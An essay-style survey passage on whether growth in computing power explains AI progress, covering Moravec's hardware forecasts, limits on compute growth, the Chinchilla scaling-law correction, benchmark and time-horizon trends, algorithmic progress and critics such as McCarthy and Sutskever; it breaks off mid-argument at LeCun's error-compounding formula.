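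Growth in training compute has three main sources. Their effects multiply, so analysts compare them on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth to the use of more chips, which at fivefold annual growth means almost twice as many chips each year (5^0.4 ≈ 1.9). Training runs have also lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. Faster chips account for most of the rest, perhaps between a quarter and two-fifths of total growth depending on the period.

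Moravec expected the price of computing to fall until a mind was cheap to run, but Epoch AI finds that most of the growth since 2010 came from higher spending. The performance of leading clusters per dollar has risen only about 1.3-fold a year (2.5 divided by 1.9). At that rate a tenfold improvement takes about eight years, so if an estimate of X is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the date when a machine becomes cheap enough shifts by more than sixteen years.

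### Were the price forecasts right?

Moravec's first price forecast, that a million dollars would buy 10^12 operations per second by 1986, was far too optimistic. The first supercomputer on the TOP500 list to reach that speed was ASCI Red in 1997, and it cost tens of millions of dollars.

Moravec's later forecast was much more accurate. People usually quote it as predicting a human-scale machine for $1,000 in the 2020s, meaning one that performs 10^14 operations per second. The Nvidia RTX 5080, a graphics card launched in January 2025 at a list price of $999, performs about 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits. The rest of the computer costs extra, but $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 by 2025. The match depends on low-precision arithmetic, which Moravec hadn't specified. His forecast was less accurate on memory, since he called for 100 million megabytes and the card has 16,000.

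Kurzweil was less accurate about cheap machines, partly because he had set a higher target. In 1999 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in about 2019, at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Even after allowing for inflation, the 2025 card is about a hundred times slower than that at 16-bit precision. He was closer on supercomputers, which he expected to reach 10^16 calculations per second by about 2010, and the K computer reached that speed in 2011.

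Renting hardware makes Moravec's threshold of 10^14 FLOP/s much easier to reach. In 2015, AI Impacts found that this much computing power cost about $3 an hour, less than the minimum wage in rich countries. H100s have since typically rented for $2 to $3 an hour, and a tenth of one is enough to reach the threshold, so the price has fallen roughly tenfold in a decade. If Moravec's estimate is right, price has not been the main obstacle for at least ten years.

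### What could stop the growth?

Chip makers can still fit more transistors on a chip, but each new generation costs more and brings smaller gains in efficiency. In his 2025 essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen", Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for his work on low-precision neural networks, argued that AI chips stopped improving in the usual way around 2018. Since then, he thinks, the gains have come from features that engineers can add only once, such as lower precision. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doubled the speed of Lux, for example, but designers can't halve the length of the numbers many more times.

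Memory has been a tighter limit than processors. A modern AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory mounted beside it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), this memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. Growth seems to be continuing despite the shortage, though more slowly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, rose by about 65% in number and doubled in computing power.

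Electricity is not especially expensive. At seven cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to train Grok 4 would have cost about $22 million, less than 5% of the total. But it is hard to build power stations and connections quickly enough. The 9 gigawatts projected for 2030 is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies could avoid needing that much power in one place by spreading a training run across several sites.

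Splitting a training run across distant sites would increase the delays between chips. During training, thousands of chips work on separate pieces of data and then combine their results before the next step. Adding chips makes each step shorter until the exchange takes longer than the calculation, after which more chips barely help. The amount of data to exchange is a bigger problem than the distance. A signal takes about ten milliseconds to travel to a site 1,000 kilometres away and back, while one step of a large run can take several seconds.

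Longer runs are also approaching a limit. Epoch estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense and that leading developers will reach this length around 2027. A simple model shows why. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date and is stuck with the chips and methods available on the day training starts. If these improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount proportional to

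L × e^(−gL),

since starting earlier means using worse chips and methods. The best length is L = 1/g. If a starting date one year later offers 3.8 times as much computing power, g is about 1.33 and the best run lasts nine months. Faster progress makes it even shorter.

Training data could run out too. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and a common rule of thumb calls for 20 tokens per parameter. For a run with D tokens, this gives

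training FLOP = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D².

With D = 3 × 10^14, the result is 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, about fifty times Grok 4's total. At fivefold growth a year, developers would reach that around the start of 2028. This limit is fairly soft, because they can also reuse text a few times, add images and video, or train models on problems with checkable answers.

Money is probably the hardest limit in the long run. Epoch AI points out that the leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so they can still grow faster than total production by taking a larger share. Once they hold most of it, they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and it can't double many more times before it takes up a large part of the world economy.

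### Will growth last until 2030?

Epoch's 2024 study of these limits concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use 400 times as much computation as Grok 4's training, and training compute would have to grow only 3.3-fold a year to reach that level by mid-2030. Electricity was the tightest constraint, followed by chip production and data, while communication delays between chips would not prevent runs more than a hundred times larger. The cluster that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects for 2030 could complete the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run in nine months at about 40% of its maximum speed. It would cost $200 billion, well below what the industry now spends in a year, though a single company or partnership would have to pay for it.

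Dettmers expected only a year or two more of worthwhile scaling. He argued that steady improvements in AI require exponentially more resources, and that better chips no longer help offset this growth. His argument is stronger on whether scaling is worth the money than on what companies can build, and they have built very large clusters since he wrote it.

Toby Ord, who surveyed the hypercomputer designs, has a different reason to expect progress to slow. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. At first, expanding it added little to the total cost of training. If the original training costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. Once both cost 100, another tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. Developers can therefore expand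 this kind of training rapidly for a few years, but they can't keep doing so without much larger budgets.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Epoch itself expects longer training runs to stop adding to growth around 2027, which would slow growth unless developers bought chips even faster. Growth will probably continue until 2030, but at less than fivefold a year. Spending can't keep rising at this rate for much longer after that, and growth would then depend mostly on better chips and how quickly factories can make them.

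### Would a brain-like computer need terawatts?

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued from energy use that thinking computers were a very long way off. He claimed that a computer with the brain's storage and processing power would need more than 10 terawatts, over half of humanity's power consumption, while the brain uses about 10 watts. Computers would have to become 10^12 times as efficient, which would take about 40 doublings, or 120 years at three years per doubling.

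Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, inferred that Krauss had used the average for the world's computers, about 25 billionths of a joule per operation. At that rate, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates of what the brain performs. Many of those computers were old and inefficient, and a good graphics card of the time needed about a six-hundredth as much energy per operation. Sandberg added that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, not every three, which cuts Krauss's 120 years to about 63.

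The claim now looks much weaker. Epoch's figures for Grok 4 imply about 1.3 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment. A machine performing 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s would therefore need 400,000 chips and about half a gigawatt, roughly half of what Colossus 2 uses. If Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, the machine would need only one chip and about as much power as an electric heater.

Sandberg's more basic objection is that a machine needn't use energy the way a brain does. A person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, and a computer does it in microseconds. Even among models of neurons, one standard model needs about 1,200 FLOP for each millisecond of activity, while a simplified one needs 13. Until somebody understands how intelligence works, the brain's energy use shows only that a mind can run on 20 watts, not that other designs need at least that much.

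### Is transformative AGI by 2043 less than 1% likely?

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made a more careful case that computing will cost too much. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, so a superhuman system that cost $1,000 an hour would not count.

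They listed ten things that must all happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

The first two factors are for inventing the algorithms and for finding a way to train AI faster than humans learn. The 0.16 is for running a human equivalent at under $25 an hour, the next 0.6 is for good, cheap robots, and the 0.46 is for making enough chips and power. The other five cover regulation, delays caused by AI, war, pandemics and economic depression. If computing were free and plentiful, the 0.16 and the 0.46 would both become 1, and the estimate would rise from less than 1% to about 5%, which is still low.

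Their forecast that the cost efficiency of chips would improve by no more than a factor of about 100 in 15 years was sensible, since the recent rate of 1.3-fold a year gives a factor of 50 to 65. Their estimate of the computing power AGI needs is weaker. They put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure, although they allowed for an AGI that needed 10,000 times more or less than the brain.

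At $2.50 an hour for an H100, $25 rents ten of them for an hour, which provides about 10^16 FLOP/s today. A hundredfold improvement would raise that to 10^18 FLOP/s, so the 16% estimate is roughly the probability that an AGI needs less than 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and over 90% likely that 10^21 is, which would suggest a probability of about 75% for 10^18.

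The 46% for production also looks low. They thought that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed only about 100,000 wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips. That is enough for roughly six million H100s, and the sites Epoch tracks already have the equivalent of more than twice that many. Raising this factor to 90% and the cost factor to 75% gives a joint probability of nearly 4%.

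Reaching 10% would also require more optimism about algorithms, robots or politics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognise that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, and they tried to make each one conditional on the others. Even so, a world that had already invented AGI algorithms and fast ways to train them would have very capable AI to help with robots and chip factories. They doubted that AI would speed up chip progress much, and a reader who disagrees would need to raise several of the probabilities at once.

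## Has more computing power made AI more capable?

By many estimates of X, supercomputers have for years been fast enough to run a mind, but nobody has built an artificial mind. Moravec's argument therefore depends on conversion, the premise that better AI soon follows faster hardware. The record partly supports this premise, since AI systems have kept improving as developers used more computation. By the best available estimate, a little under half of the recent gain in benchmark scores comes from larger training runs, and the rest comes from better methods and data. But some of those methods work well only at large scale, so the effects of computation and methods are hard to separate.

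### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec argues that AI improves at the pace of researchers' hardware, and his main evidence is a period when that hardware barely improved. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the machine running a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) attributes this to budgets that fell as fast as computer prices. American defence money gave AI laboratories access to $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s. Researchers then used $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in the decade, all at roughly the same speed.

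Once researchers were using ordinary personal computers, budgets could hardly fall further, so AI programs finally benefited from faster chips and had about 500 MIPS by 1998. Moravec reported that machines were suddenly reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country. He wrote that in computer vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 1,000 MIPS to get a rough three-dimensional sense of the surroundings. The extra power also changed how people wrote programs. They tuned everything by hand at 1 MIPS, but at 100 MIPS a program had so many settings that it did better if it learned them from examples.

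Moravec used computer chess as a comparison because computer companies had lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the stall. The top programs' ratings rose from 800, a novice's level, in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Moravec credits a handful of good ideas and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. If the extra search explained the whole rise, each tenfold increase would have added about 270 points.

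### Hanson's objection

But chess may have been a special case. Hanson pointed out that Moravec's success stories (chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition) all came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the limit there. Those researchers had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, they had no particular reason to expect faster hardware to help them.

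Moravec replied that McCarthy and the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had made a giant mistake in trying to reproduce intelligence from only the conscious part of human thought. He argued that most thought was unconscious and needed trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of knowledge. Hanson then asked whether progress in acquiring those terabytes would also track hardware. Moravec never quite answered. He accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got 100 trillion operations per second, but he thought that computing power determined the rate of progress under the conditions of the time.

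Later events have mostly favoured Moravec on this point. Language models acquire knowledge by training on text, which takes a great deal of computing power but doesn't require anyone to enter the facts by hand. Problems that had seemed limited by knowledge became limited largely by compute. Hanson's distinction still matters, though, because this approach worked only after people had put trillions of words online and researchers had found a method for learning from them.

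Hanson suggested firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec responded with a model of 1,000 researchers, in which each researcher costs $100,000 a year and so does each workstation. A workstation starts at 100 MIPS, the price of computing halves every year, and full AI requires 100 million MIPS. That is a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings, so the 1,000 researchers reach full AI around year 20. If only ten remain, each can have a machine that costs $10 million a year and is a hundred times as powerful. That is equivalent to between six and seven doublings, so AI becomes possible in year 14.

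The dates in this model come only from the hardware, and Moravec didn't estimate how long the necessary discoveries would take. Hanson replied that a complete model would need to include the number of trials required, the cost of each, and how the rate of successful trials depends on both people and machines. He noted that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of researchers once the hardware became cheap enough.

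Fast hardware could also be hard to use. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. Because the processors communicated slowly, he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, twice the speed of the computer on his desk. So even the few laboratories that had unusually powerful machines did not provide a clean test of his claim.

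### The Bitter Lesson

Twenty years later, the computer scientist Rich Sutton made a similar claim about methods in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have ultimately beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Researchers tend to plan as if their computers will never get faster, so building in what they know seems the only way to improve a program. This helps for the length of a typical project, but in the longer run, as computing becomes far cheaper, it stops helping or gets in the way.

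Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using statistical methods that did much more computation. In Go, researchers spent decades trying to avoid large searches, and then programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves made most of that work irrelevant. Sutton concludes that two methods, search and learning, seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

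Sutton's claim is weaker than people sometimes take it to be. He gives no estimate of the computing power a mind needs and no date for AGI. He also recognizes that computing power needs a suitable method, writing that speech recognition and the games advanced once "a means was found to put it to good use". His claim still allows researchers to build in some structure, such as convolution, which modern vision networks use to apply the same small filter to every part of an image.

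Three of his four examples are also from the fields on Hanson's list, and he chose them knowing how they had turned out. He does not count the general methods that still failed when given more computation. His essay is good advice for a researcher choosing between two approaches, but it doesn't help predict how far the better one will go.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are an attempt to make that prediction for neural networks. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token in a text is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token, and its overall loss is the average over a large amount of text. A model with a loss of 1.97 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

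Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what people will write.
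- A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training.

Training a language model takes about 6ND floating-point operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. More compute can remove only the "reducible" loss, which is the part of the model's prediction error that comes from its limited size and limited training data.

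The published exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If a developer with ten times as much compute divides it evenly, the model and the training data each become √10, or about 3.2, times as large. The model-size term then shrinks to 3.2^(−0.34), or 68% of its previous value, and the data term to 3.2^(−0.28), or 72%. Tenfold compute therefore leaves about 70% of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times as much compute.

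The original fit contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the position and colour of dots in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. They got α = 0.348, β = 0.366 and E = 1.82, compared with the original E = 1.69. The original team had averaged errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made its software stop before finding the best fit, as one of its lead authors confirmed. The same mistake produced a confidence interval so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. With the corrected exponents, using ten times as much compute leaves about 66% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 50 times as much compute.

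*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes another independent reading of the figure, which supports the wider margin of error. The practical advice still holds after the correction. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, the best ratio of data to parameters hardly changes with compute as long as α and β are nearly equal, and the corrected values are closer together than the old ones.

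People use these laws to predict the results of training runs larger than any they have tried, which is riskier than describing past runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test that fitted the formula to small runs and used it to predict larger ones, the largest of which used 50 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The smooth curve is strong evidence that more compute lowers the loss, but weaker evidence of how much the loss would fall with a thousand times more compute.

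### Why lower loss is not general ability

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The two models took about the same compute to train. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, a difference of just over 1%. But Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher.

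A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. A model can predict nearly every word of a mathematical proof from grammar and style but still miss the one step that makes it valid. Learning that step barely lowers the average loss. The formula has no term for reasoning or planning, so one can't use it to work out the loss at which a model could run a company or do original science.

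The usual reply is that predicting text very well requires real abilities. To predict the last line of a worked physics problem reliably, a model must be able to solve it. That is a good reason to expect abilities to improve as loss falls, and they have. But eliminating the remaining reducible loss might not give a model every ability a general intelligence needs. People rarely write down how they keep a project going for months or learn a job from their colleagues. A model could become excellent at predicting text without being able to do either, so researchers have to measure ability separately from loss.

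### The benchmark record

Most AI benchmarks are useful for only a short time, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and slope α, and fitted

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

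where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. Overlapping tests connect models that never took the same one, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on it, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored 167 in September 2026. No score on the scale marks human-level intelligence, and a single number doesn't show how models differ in what they are good at. For example, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall scores, and worse on one that involved images.

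METR's "time horizon" is easier to interpret. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The table shows both measures. The horizons come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The capability scores for o1 and GPT-5 are for their highest reasoning settings.

| Model | Released | Capability score | 50% time horizon |
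|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not included | 12 hours |

The latest time horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and failed too few to set an upper limit. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, at the edge of what METR could measure, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

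The measured horizon also depends on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's tasks must also be ones a computer can mark automatically. Critics such as Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argue that these tasks are a poor guide to real work.

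ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which a player has to work out the rules without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the puzzles in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September, the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers.

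### How much of the gain came from training compute?

Ho and colleagues separated the effect of compute from other causes by comparing models within three Llama families. Meta had trained each family in several sizes with the same recipe, so its models differed in compute and little else. Within a family, capability rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, with an average slope of 0.168. Multiplying compute by ten therefore adds about 0.39 units of capability (0.168 × ln 10), whether the model is small or large.

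According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. That should add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would add about 0.30 units a year even if compute stayed the same. The total, 0.57, is very close to the 0.55 units that the best models gained. By this calculation, training compute accounted for a little under half of the progress on Ho and colleagues' scale.

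The estimate is less precise than the close match makes it look. The slope varies from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, and the gain from algorithms could be from 0.1 to 0.5 units. Compute could therefore account for between about a tenth and four-fifths of the progress.

A similar estimate is possible for time horizons, which Ho and colleagues could predict fairly well from capability scores. On their formula, ten times as much compute lengthens the tasks a model can do about fourfold. Fivefold yearly growth in compute would therefore lengthen them 2.7-fold each year, while the whole trend lengthens them 7.6-fold. Compute again accounts for about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Moravec's claim therefore holds in a loose sense, since computing power and task length have both multiplied steadily, but the growth in computing power accounts for only part of the growth in task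 length.

No such estimate is possible for ARC-AGI-3, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6 Astra's training compute and because scores on a test can jump from nearly zero to over half after a moderate gain in ability if most of its puzzles are about equally hard. However, at fivefold growth a year, the compute of the largest runs would have only a little more than doubled in the six months between March and September. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses didn't come from training, because the model was the same. The critic Gary Marcus suspects that tools also explain much of the recent progress on METR's tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he notes that METR's graph doesn't show whether the gains came from larger models or from additions such as code interpreters.

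GPT-5 is the clearest case of progress without a larger training run. Epoch AI found that OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a difference equal to a year of normal progress. With the methods used for the Llama models, closing that gap would have taken about 28 times as much compute.

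### Algorithms that need scale

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that it falls sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The safety report cites a range of twofold to sixfold a year. An earlier study, also led by Ho, found a 2.8-fold fall each year, or a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Cotra had expected a fall of only 1.3-fold a year.

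In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency came from. They trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the period and measured how much each one reduced the compute needed. Most cut it by less than half. Together, all the changes they tested cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7. Even with generous estimates for changes they hadn't tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold improvement in small models.

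The missing progress seems to appear only in large models. The most important change was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they trained the models to lower losses. By extrapolation, the switch reduced the computing power needed for the training runs of 2023 by a factor of about 350. The better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found reduced it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

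This result is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, so a small error in the LSTM's scaling would change the answer considerably. But if the result is roughly right, compute and algorithms shouldn't be treated as separate contributions, because the transformer would have been little use on a small computer and LSTMs would have wasted most of a huge computer's power.

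This supports one argument in Moravec's 1976 essay, that researchers need powerful machines to find out which ideas work. An invention that matters only at large scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment. A slowdown in hardware progress would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress too.

Better training data is another competing explanation. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design with improvements in training text. In 2019 a standard open collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 the best open collections drew on the whole web and used trained filters to keep the text that improved a model most. Their small-scale results suggest that better data contributed more than better model design, though they call it naive to conclude that better data explains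 most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data, but warns that changing some assumptions could move the estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

The NanoGPT speedrun clearly shows what better methods can do on fixed hardware. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. This looks like much faster progress than Gundlach and colleagues found in small models, but the speedrun measures time rather than FLOP, so its results also include gains from keeping the chips busier.

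### Reinforcement learning and inference

GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 partly because developers had found new uses for compute. Until 2024 they spent nearly all of it on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They then expanded reinforcement learning, using mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Ord calculated that this added little to the total cost at first, so a developer could get a large improvement without a larger training run.

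The resulting "reasoning models" also use more compute each time they answer a question. They write out a long chain of intermediate steps, try different approaches and correct some of their mistakes. Another way to spend more compute on a question is to make many separate attempts. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution, then 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of producing at least one correct solution. This works well for computer programs and formal proofs, but helps much less with a business plan, because nobody can quickly check which of the 20 is right.

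Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance as much as using about ten times the pretraining compute. If so, the switch would explain more than half of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on Ho and colleagues' scale. It would also explain why the best models' rate of improvement almost doubled in 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But Ho and colleagues date the change to April, a few months before the first reasoning model, and their method often finds accelerations that aren't there. Its false-alarm rate averaged 38% in simulations. Still, METR's time horizons show a similar change at about the same time.

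This progress came from both compute and algorithms. Reinforcement learning and long answers use a great deal of computation, and a model's score often rises with the amount, so people who look only at pretraining will underestimate how much compute contributes. But developers also had to discover how to train a model to use the extra thinking time. GPT-5 is evidence against the view that AI improves only when training runs get bigger. It is much weaker evidence against Sutton's view, because developers scaled up search and learning, the methods he favors.

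### When AI does the research

Since late 2025, AI may have become an important cause of its own progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the benchmark index Anthropic uses, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work.

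If those figures are right, AI assistance accounts for nearly two-fifths of Anthropic's current rate of progress (80% of the extra 0.9, divided by 1.9). METR calls the 80% very uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The acceleration is also harder to see in released models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

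AI systems have been less impressive when working alone. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a heavily optimised NanoGPT record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster respectively, and the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. These results are consistent with METR's findings at Anthropic, where researchers said they still used the models mainly as assistants.

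If METR is right, the acceleration is close to what Moravec hoped for in 1976, when he expected better software tools to speed up the search for better software. Compute would also contribute indirectly, because AI assistants need chips to run on, and estimates based on training runs leave this out. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would seriously slow Anthropic in the following 12 months, but its view of these obstacles had changed several times during the review.

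## Why do critics say that computing power is not enough?

Most critics of Moravec's argument accept that more computing power has made AI more capable, but doubt it will be enough for AGI. Some think researchers still lack essential ideas that more hardware would not supply. Others argue that learning to behave like a person would take an impossible amount of computation, or that no computer could reproduce a mind at all.

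### McCarthy's missing ideas

John McCarthy replied to Moravec's essay within months. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that the ideas of the time were not guaranteed to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, which was a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also believed that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough.

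McCarthy also rejected Moravec's claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, calling it "simply false". By Moravec's own estimates, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours, to process one picture of a million points fully. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer machine, the KL-10, would cut the job to nine hours. McCarthy argued that if a brute-force solution existed, somebody could therefore demonstrate it on a single picture.

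This is a good objection, because a patient researcher could run a finished program once even on slow hardware. But slow hardware does make it harder to find the program, which usually takes many runs.

The later history of computer vision supports both McCarthy and Moravec. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a neural network that was far better than earlier programs at recognising objects in photographs. It needs about 1.4 billion arithmetic operations to classify a picture, so a PDP-10 with enough memory could have done it in less than half an hour. But training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which would have taken a PDP-10 about 15,000 years. McCarthy was right that nobody in 1976 knew how to solve the problem, and perhaps also that computers then could have run a solution. However, the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet had a combined speed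 about three million times that of a PDP-10. McCarthy had already conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase that Moravec wanted.

### The scaling debate since 2025

Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies could reliably improve their models by adding data and computing power. He thought AI was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers", and he did not expect another hundredfold increase in scale to transform what models can do.

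Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. A model may do very well on programming tests, but when asked to fix a bug it introduces a second one, and when asked to fix that, it brings back the first. He compared such a model to a student who has practised 10,000 hours for programming contests. Another student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

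Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta around the end of 2025 to start his own company, has argued for years that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. One of his arguments is mathematical. Suppose each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer off course. The chance that n tokens in a row are all right is then

(1 − e)^n.

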